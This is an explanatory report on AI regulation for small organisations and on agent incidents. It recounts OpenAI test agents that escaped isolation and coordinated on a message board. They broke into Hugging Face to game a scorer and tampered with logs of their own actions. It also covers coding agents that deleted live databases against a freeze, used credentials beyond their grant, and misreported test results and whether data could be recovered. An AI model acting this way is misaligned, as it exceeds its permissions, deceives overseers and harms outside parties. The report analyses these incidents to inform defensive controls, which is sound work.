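| SMC with 600 staff | €120 million | €3.6 million | €35 million |
| Large company with 5,000 staff | €1 billion | €30 million | €70 million |

Before the Omnibus, the 600-person company could have been fined up to €15 million for breaching a deployer's duties. Authorities must consider a company's size and the harm done when they set a fine.

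### A small firm with heavier duties than a large one

The invented large company gives its 5,000 employees one of the most capable models on sale to draft letters, which they check before sending. The software company's screening tool relies on a much weaker model. If that tool comes onto the market after December 2027, the two companies' duties as deployers compare as follows:

| Duty under the AI Act | Software company, 60 staff, screens applicants | Large company, 5,000 staff, drafts letters |
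|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | yes | yes |
| Follow the provider's instructions | yes | no |
| Assign trained people to oversee the system | yes | no |
| Check the data it controls | yes | no |
| Monitor, report incidents and keep logs | yes | no |
| Tell people that AI helps decide about them | yes | no |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | no | no |

The large company may still have duties under other laws, for instance if the letters contain personal data. But an unsuitable draft does the company little harm when an employee rewrites it, while an applicant whom the tool ranks last may never find out why they weren't called. The software company might screen 600 applicants a year, whose chances depend on how well the tool and the recruiter work together.

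### Is regulating by use worth the cost?

The best argument for regulating by use is that the deployer controls things the provider can't see, such as which data go in and whether staff are willing to overrule the system's ranking of applicants. A rejected applicant also suffers the same harm whether the employer has 60 employees or 60,000, so exempting small employers would leave many people unprotected.

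ACT told policymakers that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. The Omnibus partly concedes this in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text. They acknowledge a heavier compliance burden than expected, but attribute it to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Without standards, a firm has to pay someone to work out what the law means, which is hardest on small firms.

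The best available estimate of the cost dates from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission expected a provider to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's price. A study for the proposal estimated that a provider without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Commission expected a user to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

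These figures predate the final text, the Omnibus and the spread of chatbots, so they are rough estimates at best. If the software company hires ten people a year, the oversight would cost €500 to €800 per hire. The company should be able to afford that, especially since a recruiter ought to read the applications anyway. A startup selling its first screening tool is in a much worse position, because a new quality management system could cost more than the tool earns in its first year.

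The complaint about cost is therefore persuasive for small providers and for firms that become providers by accident, but much weaker for ordinary deployers. The simplified forms and quality management rules rightly target these providers. These measures would help accidental providers more if a chatbot supplier couldn't end its duty to cooperate by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

No compliance estimate includes the harm to applicants that may follow if an employer gives up a screening tool to avoid the duties and goes back to choosing by hand. Human recruiters can be biased too, and if the tool would have been fairer, applicants lose from a rule meant to protect them. This is a reason to keep the deployer's duties cheap to meet, and good-practice guidance from the authorities would help with that more than an exemption.

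A more serious weakness is that a list of uses covers only the dangers its drafters anticipated. Maintaining ordinary business software isn't on the high-risk list, so the software company has more duties for a tool that ranks applicants than for a coding agent that could delete its customers' data. A rule that took an agent's permissions into account would fit this case better. A list of uses also wouldn't have much effect on a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. For that risk, the Act relies on its separate rules for model providers.

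### Models that stay inside a developer

Huijts argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market, so it may not cover an incident in a controlled test. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places one on the market, and the Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

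The gap may be somewhat narrower than Huijts suggests. A recital to the Act indicates that an internal model can count as on the market if a provider needs it to deliver a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model that writes much of a commercial chatbot's code meets that description. A model used only to run experiments for developing its successor probably doesn't, and that is the use Amodei worries about most.

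Unlike general-purpose models, AI systems come under the Act as soon as an organisation puts them into service for its own use. If the software company built its own tool for ranking applicants and never sold it, it would still be the provider of a high-risk system. But a frontier developer could use a far more capable model for internal research without taking on any of the systemic-risk duties.

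## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and agent failures at smaller organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could break into software when the models broke into Hugging Face. The AI Act may not cover internal testing. Ordinary businesses don't run tests like this, but several small ones have lost data to agents that did things nobody had asked for.

### What happened in July

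The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

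OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and improvised a message board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The figures come from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which investigated at OpenAI's request using transcripts OpenAI supplied.

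According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents declined to take part and described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents could already produce a flag for any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had earned the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found a flag, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

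Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, but at the time of the disclosure it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents might have used the same access to alter models that other organisations download, which would have been far worse.

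Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, Forlini reports. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

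OpenAI has since locked away Internal Model 1, delayed training runs and isolated its test environments more strictly. Automated monitors must now check the chain of thought (written reasoning) of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

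### Which conditions an ordinary deployment shares

The software company and the accountancy firm can both rent GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. That model reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset, while the unreleased model did most of the damage. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The gap in model capability between a frontier laboratory and its customers will therefore narrow.

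Customers normally get a model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test to measure the most they could do. In a later evaluation, it added ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, and reported that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A company that builds its own agent has to write its own instructions and software, so it may not get the same protection. The university gets even less protection because no supplier runs its model.

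Few deployments have close to 1,200 agents. In July the agents pooled their discoveries, so one could continue where another had got stuck. A company with five agents would gain much less from this. But one of the failures could happen with only two agents. An agent had stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting in its reasoning that the code could do real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

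The agents also had a long time to work. OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do, and the agents that used the most were the main participants. A small firm pays for every token and will rarely leave an agent running for days, so a long, inventive attack is less likely there. An ordinary deletion, however, takes little time. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that deleted about 48,000 of a developer's working files in less than two minutes. The article relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weaker evidence than the database cases below.

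An ordinary deployment often has weaker network restrictions than OpenAI's test did. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and let them install only certain software packages. A business usually gives its coding agent internet access so that it can look things up and manage cloud services. Such an agent can reach other systems without first escaping an isolated environment.

Monitoring is probably weak at most small firms as well. OpenAI had monitors for chain-of-thought reasoning but didn't run them on this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company with 60 staff is unlikely to have anyone on duty at night, and even a response within 30 minutes would be too late to stop a deletion that takes seconds. Small firms therefore need controls that block dangerous actions before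 they happen.

Task difficulty also mattered. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress, who thinks roughly 200 impossible tasks essentially triggered the incident. OpenAI says only that some tasks may have no known solution. An agent at a small firm can get stuck on something much simpler, such as a password that doesn't work, and may also look for a way around it when it should stop and ask.

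### Three small organisations that lost a live database

Agents deleted production databases at three small organisations between July 2025 and April 2026. These databases hold the live data that a business and its customers depend on.

The earliest case involved SaaStr, a business community for software founders. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. The agent was meant to do development work but also had write access to the live database. Tom's Hardware reports that it deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

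The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but according to Fortune (2025), he did so manually. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separation alone would have prevented this deletion, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of data from DataTalks.Club, an online course site. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent advised him not to put both sites on the same infrastructure, but he didn't want the trouble and expense of running two set-ups.

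The agent used Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy whole sets of servers, networks and databases. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the tool couldn't distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it destroyed the live system along with its recovery snapshots. Grigorev got the data back with help from AWS. According to Fortune (2026), he later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes. He could have caught the mistake by reading the list of planned deletions before approving it, and separate infrastructure would have protected the courses even if he hadn't.

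PocketOS is the best-documented case because both the company and its host have published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found credentials that didn't match. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file.

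PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token only to manage web addresses. But the token gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its host. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

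Railway eventually recovered everything. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps disaster backups at another site. Deletions made through Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay, but deletions requested directly by other software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to these, so a customer in the same situation could now undo the deletion.

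Crane writes that every Railway token gave full control, while Railway's Abdelwahab says the company offered narrower ones but didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's ordinary tokens can be limited to one workspace, project or environment, which would have protected data outside those limits. PocketOS needed a token that could change web addresses but not delete data, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention an ordinary token of that kind. Whichever account is right, PocketOS would have avoided the deletion if it had kept the token where the agent couldn't read it.

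All three organisations got their data back, but none could be sure at the time that they would. SaaStr's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and the other two organisations depended on help from their hosts. Lemkin had forbidden changes at SaaStr, and PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent. Written instructions are worth having, but an agent that misreads or ignores them can still do whatever its credentials allow.

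### When someone else's agent causes the harm

An organisation that uses no agents can still be harmed by someone else's. PocketOS's customers, mostly small businesses, lost a Saturday's records because of a choice of tools they probably knew nothing about. The July incident also affected outsiders besides Hugging Face. One agent took control of an application that a customer had hosted on Modal, an AI cloud platform. OpenAI reports that the agent found nothing useful there but kept its access and used it as a base for later attacks.

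OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four online services during the incident. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. In other tests, they entered a few more accounts. OpenAI doesn't identify the owners, so it is unclear how many were small organisations. But the agents weren't targeting particular owners, and a firm of any size can accidentally publish a password in its code.

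According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and says that Anthropic's agents have also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. The number of incidents doesn't show how often outsiders were harmed, because an agent can break a rule without leaving its developer's network.

Cleaning up after an attack takes skills that smaller victims often lack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and wanted AI models to analyse it. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then finished the work in hours with an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises others to have such a model ready. That is reasonable advice for a company that runs AI infrastructure, but it would make more sense for the accountancy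 firm to have an agreement in place with a security company it can call.

Organisations can also make themselves harder to exploit in this way. After the attack, Hugging Face recommended that all its users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. The university, which downloads models from such platforms, could do both in an afternoon. It could also search its public code for passwords, which would also help against human attackers.

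### How much harm, and how likely

A rough formula separates the size of the harm from its likelihood:

expected loss per year ≈ actions per year × chance of a destructive mistake per action × loss per mistake

The number of staff doesn't appear in the formula. The accountancy firm's model takes no actions, so the firm has no loss of this kind, even if it grows from 40 staff to 4,000. Suppose the software company's agent takes 1,000 actions on each of 250 working days, and one action in a million destroys live data. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^250,000, or about 22%.

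If the data can't be recovered and the company loses $400,000, the expected loss is 250,000 × 10⁻⁶ × $400,000 = $100,000 a year. If the company can restore the data within hours and loses only $4,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. Using the agent half as much would also halve the expected loss, but good backups reduce it by 99% without reducing the work the agent does.

The one-in-a-million rate is only an assumption. Public reports cover the times agents deleted something but not the days when nothing happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. TechRadar notes that agents rarely delete whole archives. Mistakes also aren't independent of one another, although the formula assumes they are. Grigorev's badly configured laptop made a disaster much more likely than it had been the day before.

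Permissions usually limit harm more reliably than an agent's good behaviour does, but only if they cover everything the agent can reach. PocketOS thought its token was only for web addresses. OpenAI's agents picked up new credentials and gained far more access than anyone had granted them. When the software company lists what its agent can do, it should include any passwords on the same machine and any accounts they open.

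Even with a careful list, a sufficiently capable model might find an unknown flaw in the software that confines it, as OpenAI's agents did. A software company of 60 people can't rule this out, so it has to rely on the developer to test for such behaviour and on the supplier's safeguards to prevent it. Frontier testing therefore helps protect the company against unlikely but severe harm, including harm to outsiders, while the company's own controls deal with more likely accidents, such as a deleted database.

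### Running an agent at the software company

The software company has to decide which changes its agent may make alone. It could divide them up as follows:

| Action | Who decides | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a separate copy | the agent | an engineer discards the copy |
| Run tests on made-up customer records | the agent | an engineer resets the test database |
| Release a new version to customers | an engineer approves it | an engineer restores the previous version |
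| Change the structure of a live database | an engineer approves it after a trial on a copy | an engineer restores a backup |
| Delete live data or backups | an engineer does it, without the agent | the host delays the deletion, so there is time to undo it |

The agent's technical permissions have to match the table, or the table is only another set of instructions. The agent needs its own account, with access to the code and the test systems but not to live data. The company should store passwords that grant broad access on a machine the agent can't read, and use short-lived access tokens. An engineer can test the permissions by logging in with the agent's account and confirming that an attempt to delete a worthless record from the live database fails.

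An engineer who took 30 seconds to check and approve each of the agent's 1,000 daily actions would need more than eight hours, and would soon stop reading them properly. If only five actions a day require approval, checking them takes two and a half minutes. Crane wants confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to a person's phone. The July incident supports this, since one agent accepted another agent's claim as authorisation. If the software company uses a second agent to review the first one's work, the second agent may recommend a release but shouldn't be able to approve it.

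**Backups.** At least one copy of the data has to be in an account that neither the agent nor its passwords can open. If that copy is made nightly, the company loses at most about a day's changes, whereas PocketOS initially had to use a three-month-old backup. The company also needs to practise restoring the data, perhaps once a quarter. Otherwise it may discover during an outage that the backup is incomplete or that the only person who knows the procedure is away.

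A log should record each action, when it happened and which account carried it out. The agent must not be able to change the log, because the agents in the July incident tampered with the records of their own actions. The company also shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation of a failure. PocketOS's agent wrote a confession when Crane asked for one, but a model can give plausible reasons that weren't its actual reasons. Railway's record of the request is better evidence of what the agent did.

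The software company should decide in advance who can switch the agent off and who tells the customers. If the agent deletes a customer's data, the customer needs to know quickly so its staff can save any records they still have. The hosting provider needs to know too, since it may hold a copy of the data that it will soon overwrite. The state frontier laws don't require a deployer to report any of this, though its contracts or data protection law may.

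METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. For a firm of 60 people, a two-page account of what the agent could access, what it did and how the company recovered would be enough for most purposes, while 1,300 transcripts and a 91-page analysis would be excessive. The firm could send its account to the agent's supplier and a public incident database. Such accounts can protect other firms. Replit and Railway both changed their products after customers complained publicly, and those changes now protect customers who never heard about the deletions.

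## Open-weight models: near-frontier capability in small institutions

The hypothetical software company can rely on its supplier to handle rare, severe failures, but the university runs a downloaded model on its own server and has no such supplier. This matters because downloadable models are only months behind the best hosted ones, which is the strongest reason to extend frontier concerns to small institutions.

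Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Businesses are interested in these models mainly because they are cheap. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. It also reports that nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more such models over the next year.

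### How far behind the frontier?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, it takes the highest-scoring open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

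The word "significantly" makes this test generous to open models. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model instead needed a higher central estimate than the closed one, the average lag would be six months.

Kimi K2.6, released in April, shows how the two tests differ. Its central estimate is 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least six months behind at the end of May. But its score has an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, so it can count as level with a later model under the generous test.

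Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, as OpenAI did with the research model that carried out most of the July attack.

In the same data, Epoch AI estimates that training took only 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, both open models close to the frontier. The Kimi K2.5 figure is slightly less than the research institute used. With methods as good as these developers use, the institute might be months behind the frontier instead of two years, and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still not cover it.

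The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber capabilities, which is more relevant to misuse. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, so it was four months behind.

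The second kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker model that was already seven months old. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer simulated networks and they had no active defenders.

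AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed. However, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that came out before April 2026. That month, two other closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

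Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support a more cautious reading. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two institutes but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

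Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two from the autumn, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports another that Mozilla published in September.

| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general capability since January 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | general capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI |
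| July 2026 | cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | general capability | just over 4 months | Mozilla, as reported by Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | cyber benchmarks, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The methods differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since July. Half a year is a reasonable planning figure for the gap in cyber capabilities. That gap gives a small institution some warning, because a freely available model may be able to do to its network by next summer whatever a frontier model can do today.

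### Near-frontier performance on one graphics card

The university's server costs far more than most small firms would spend on AI, but an older estimate suggests that much cheaper hardware can run models that are nearly as capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on one composite index in July 2025, less than eight months after OpenAI's o1 was released with a score of 52. But GPT-5, the new frontier, scored 69 a week after the Qwen3 model.

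Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The estimate is also more than a year old and predates the rapid growth in agents that work for hours.

In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman more recently forecast that a gaming GPU with 32 GB of memory will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models of February 2026 on AISI's short cyber tasks, so the card would be nearly two years behind the best closed models on those tasks. Osman calls his forecast conservative, but it is one practitioner's judgement. A longer lag is plausible for demanding work, because long tasks expose weaknesses that short tests miss.

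If either estimate is right, the accountancy firm could run a useful model on a computer under a desk within a few years. A law to supervise everyone who runs such a model would therefore have to cover private homes as well as institutions.

### What changes when nobody else runs the model

AISI explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to screen requests, block individual users, fix a weakness in every copy or withdraw the model, and that users can remove the safeguards built into the model.

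Suppose a student asks the university's model for help breaking into other students' accounts. A supplier hosting the model might notice and block the student. If the university runs the model on its own server, nobody will notice unless the university keeps logs and someone looks at them. But the university can trace a request to a named student and talk to them, while a supplier may know only an email address and a payment card.

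The university also takes over responsibility for updates. When researchers find a weakness in the model, the developer may publish a better version but can't install that version on anyone else's server. The university has to hear about the new version, download it, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. If no one is assigned this work, the old version may stay in use for years.

A model that the supplier can't withdraw also has advantages. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June wouldn't stop a copy running on the university's server, and the provider can't change the model while a research project is under way. Private data stays on the premises. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for regulated work, sensitive data and authorised security testing.

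An organisation can also use an open-weight model without hosting it. If the software company rents access from a cloud company that runs GLM-5.3, the cloud company can still monitor requests and cut off customers. These safeguards protect less than they would with a closed model, because a customer who wants to avoid monitoring can run the same weights elsewhere. But they give an honest firm with no security staff much of the protection it would lose by self-hosting.

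### How many agents could the university run?

Part of the worry about frontier companies is the sheer number of agents they can run. A rough formula gives the number that fit on a server at the same time:

agents ≈ GPUs × tokens per second per GPU ÷ tokens per second per agent

Hivenet, which sells GPU computing, measured about 3,750 tokens per second from a small model on one A100, an older data-centre GPU, handling many requests at once. At that rate, eight A100s would produce about 30,000 tokens per second. The calculation assumes the model had 8 billion parameters.

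The calculation assumes that a model's speed falls in proportion to the number of parameters it uses for each token. It also assumes that a near-frontier model uses 40 billion parameters per token. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token.

An agent that writes continuously might use 50 tokens per second, and one that spends most of its time waiting for programs to finish might average 10, though these figures are also assumptions.

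| Model on the eight-GPU server | Parameters used per token | Tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second | Agents at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 30,000 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 10,900 | about 220 | about 1,100 |
| Near-frontier model | 40 billion | 6,000 | 120 | 600 |

With a near-frontier model, the university could run about 120 to 600 agents, which is 10% to 50% of the roughly 1,200 in OpenAI's July test and 0.4% to 2% of the roughly 30,000 that Anthropic has reported running.

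The true number could easily be three times higher or lower. Agents repeatedly reread long files, which uses computing power that isn't reflected in the number of output tokens, but the university's GPUs would be faster than an A100. Memory could also rule out the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, but eight A100s have at most 640 GB. To fit it, the university would have to compress the model to about half a byte per parameter, which may make it somewhat less accurate.

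The university could exceed the server's limit by renting more GPUs. Running 1,200 near-frontier agents at 50 tokens per second would take ten such servers, or 80 GPUs. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that costs $200 an hour. Running 30,000 would take 2,000 GPUs, as many as the research institute can arrange for a training run.

A small institution could therefore afford to run as many agents as were used in July for a day or two, though it would rarely have a reason to. It would have more trouble matching the July agents' capability and the unusually long reasoning OpenAI allowed them. The number still matters for oversight, because a university that can start 120 agents can't have a person watch each one.

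### Who should control open weights?

The Chinese model Kimi K3 set off a public dispute about open weights in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to US frontier performance, and American companies responded with an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories on 24 July, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

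The signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Fable 5 suspension supports the second point. The signatories also argue that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. This argument is weaker, because a fix protects only those who install it, and someone who wants to misuse the model won't install it.

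The letter, which Microsoft organised and publishes in full, also defends distillation as a legitimate technique. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction from closed models, without sweeping restrictions on distillation.

Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company doesn't want to ban open-weight models. He wants to keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon that could take years to defend against. He argues that testing before release should settle questions about such risks.

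Companies on both sides of the open-weight debate have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to organizations that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the closed developers' safety concerns are sincere, but that cheap open competitors also threaten their business. These financial interests are a reason to check both sides' claims against evidence from government testers such as AISI.

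#### Control at release

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, whose position is the simplest: the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Release is the last point at which one decision covers every copy of a model, so control there is far more effective than anything a user can do later.

Its weakness is jurisdiction, because most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, and US or European regulators can't easily stop them from publishing weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The Next Web reports that even the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks leaves out open models. Hedlin wants the US to develop safer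 open-weight models of its own, which would give institutions a better choice but wouldn't remove the dangerous models.

#### Duties on whoever runs the model

Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, places more responsibility on the user. He told Cybernews that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities and that a business must secure the whole system in which it uses a model.

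Regulating institutions that host their own models works well against accidents. A university that limits its agents' permissions will have fewer accidents, whatever model it uses. Such regulation does almost nothing against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads the same weights won't register with a regulator or keep logs. Heavy duties on self-hosting institutions would therefore fall on the users least likely to cause grave harm.

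#### Stronger defences in society

If neither developers nor users can keep a capability away from attackers, defenders have to prepare for attacks that use it. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. Papadatos considers Delangue's claim overstated. According to The Next Web, a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

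A report from October partly supports Papadatos. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Even an institution that installed every update on the day it arrived would have been exposed until then. The best remedy is for browser makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would protect small institutions without any effort on their part. Fast updates, separate backups and restricted accounts would limit the damage from the remaining attacks.

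### Should only the added risk count?

Defenders of open models often argue that a regulator should count only the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, older models and ordinary hacking tools. They reason that if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives honest users of it.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* reaches a similar conclusion by a slightly different argument. It argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous and that government restrictions on them are the greater risk. By contrast, Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

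Some evidence suggests the added risk has been small so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced cyber incidents. But the respondents were individuals, so the polls could miss attacks on organisations, and they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

The comparison also depends on the starting point. Suppose each new open model adds 10% to the risk that existed before it. Each release looks minor, but after seven releases the risk has nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). A regulator can avoid missing this increase by comparing each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous release. It should also consider that an open model can add risk even if it can't do anything new, because a closed model with the same capabilities has a supplier watching for misuse.

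I find the argument convincing for institutions that run a model but less so for developers that release one. The weights are already public, so requiring the university to guard its copy like a frontier company would cost a lot and achieve almost nothing. But a developer that publishes a model more dangerous than any other available adds risk and can't undo the release.

### What to ask of the university and of the developer

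The sensible duties for a self-hosting institution concern what happens on its own server. The university should give every user a personal account, keep logs and have someone review unusual activity. It should also decide how many agents a user may run, which networks they can reach and who can switch them off. These controls don't require a research team, and most also help against ordinary misuse.

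After each fine-tuning run, the university should check that the new version still refuses a fixed set of requests that the original model refused. This matters even though the run is far too small to make the university a new model provider under EU law. The university lacks the experts and secure procedures to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it can read the published assessments by AISI and CAISI before choosing a model. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, so a university that chose it would need stricter access rules of its own.

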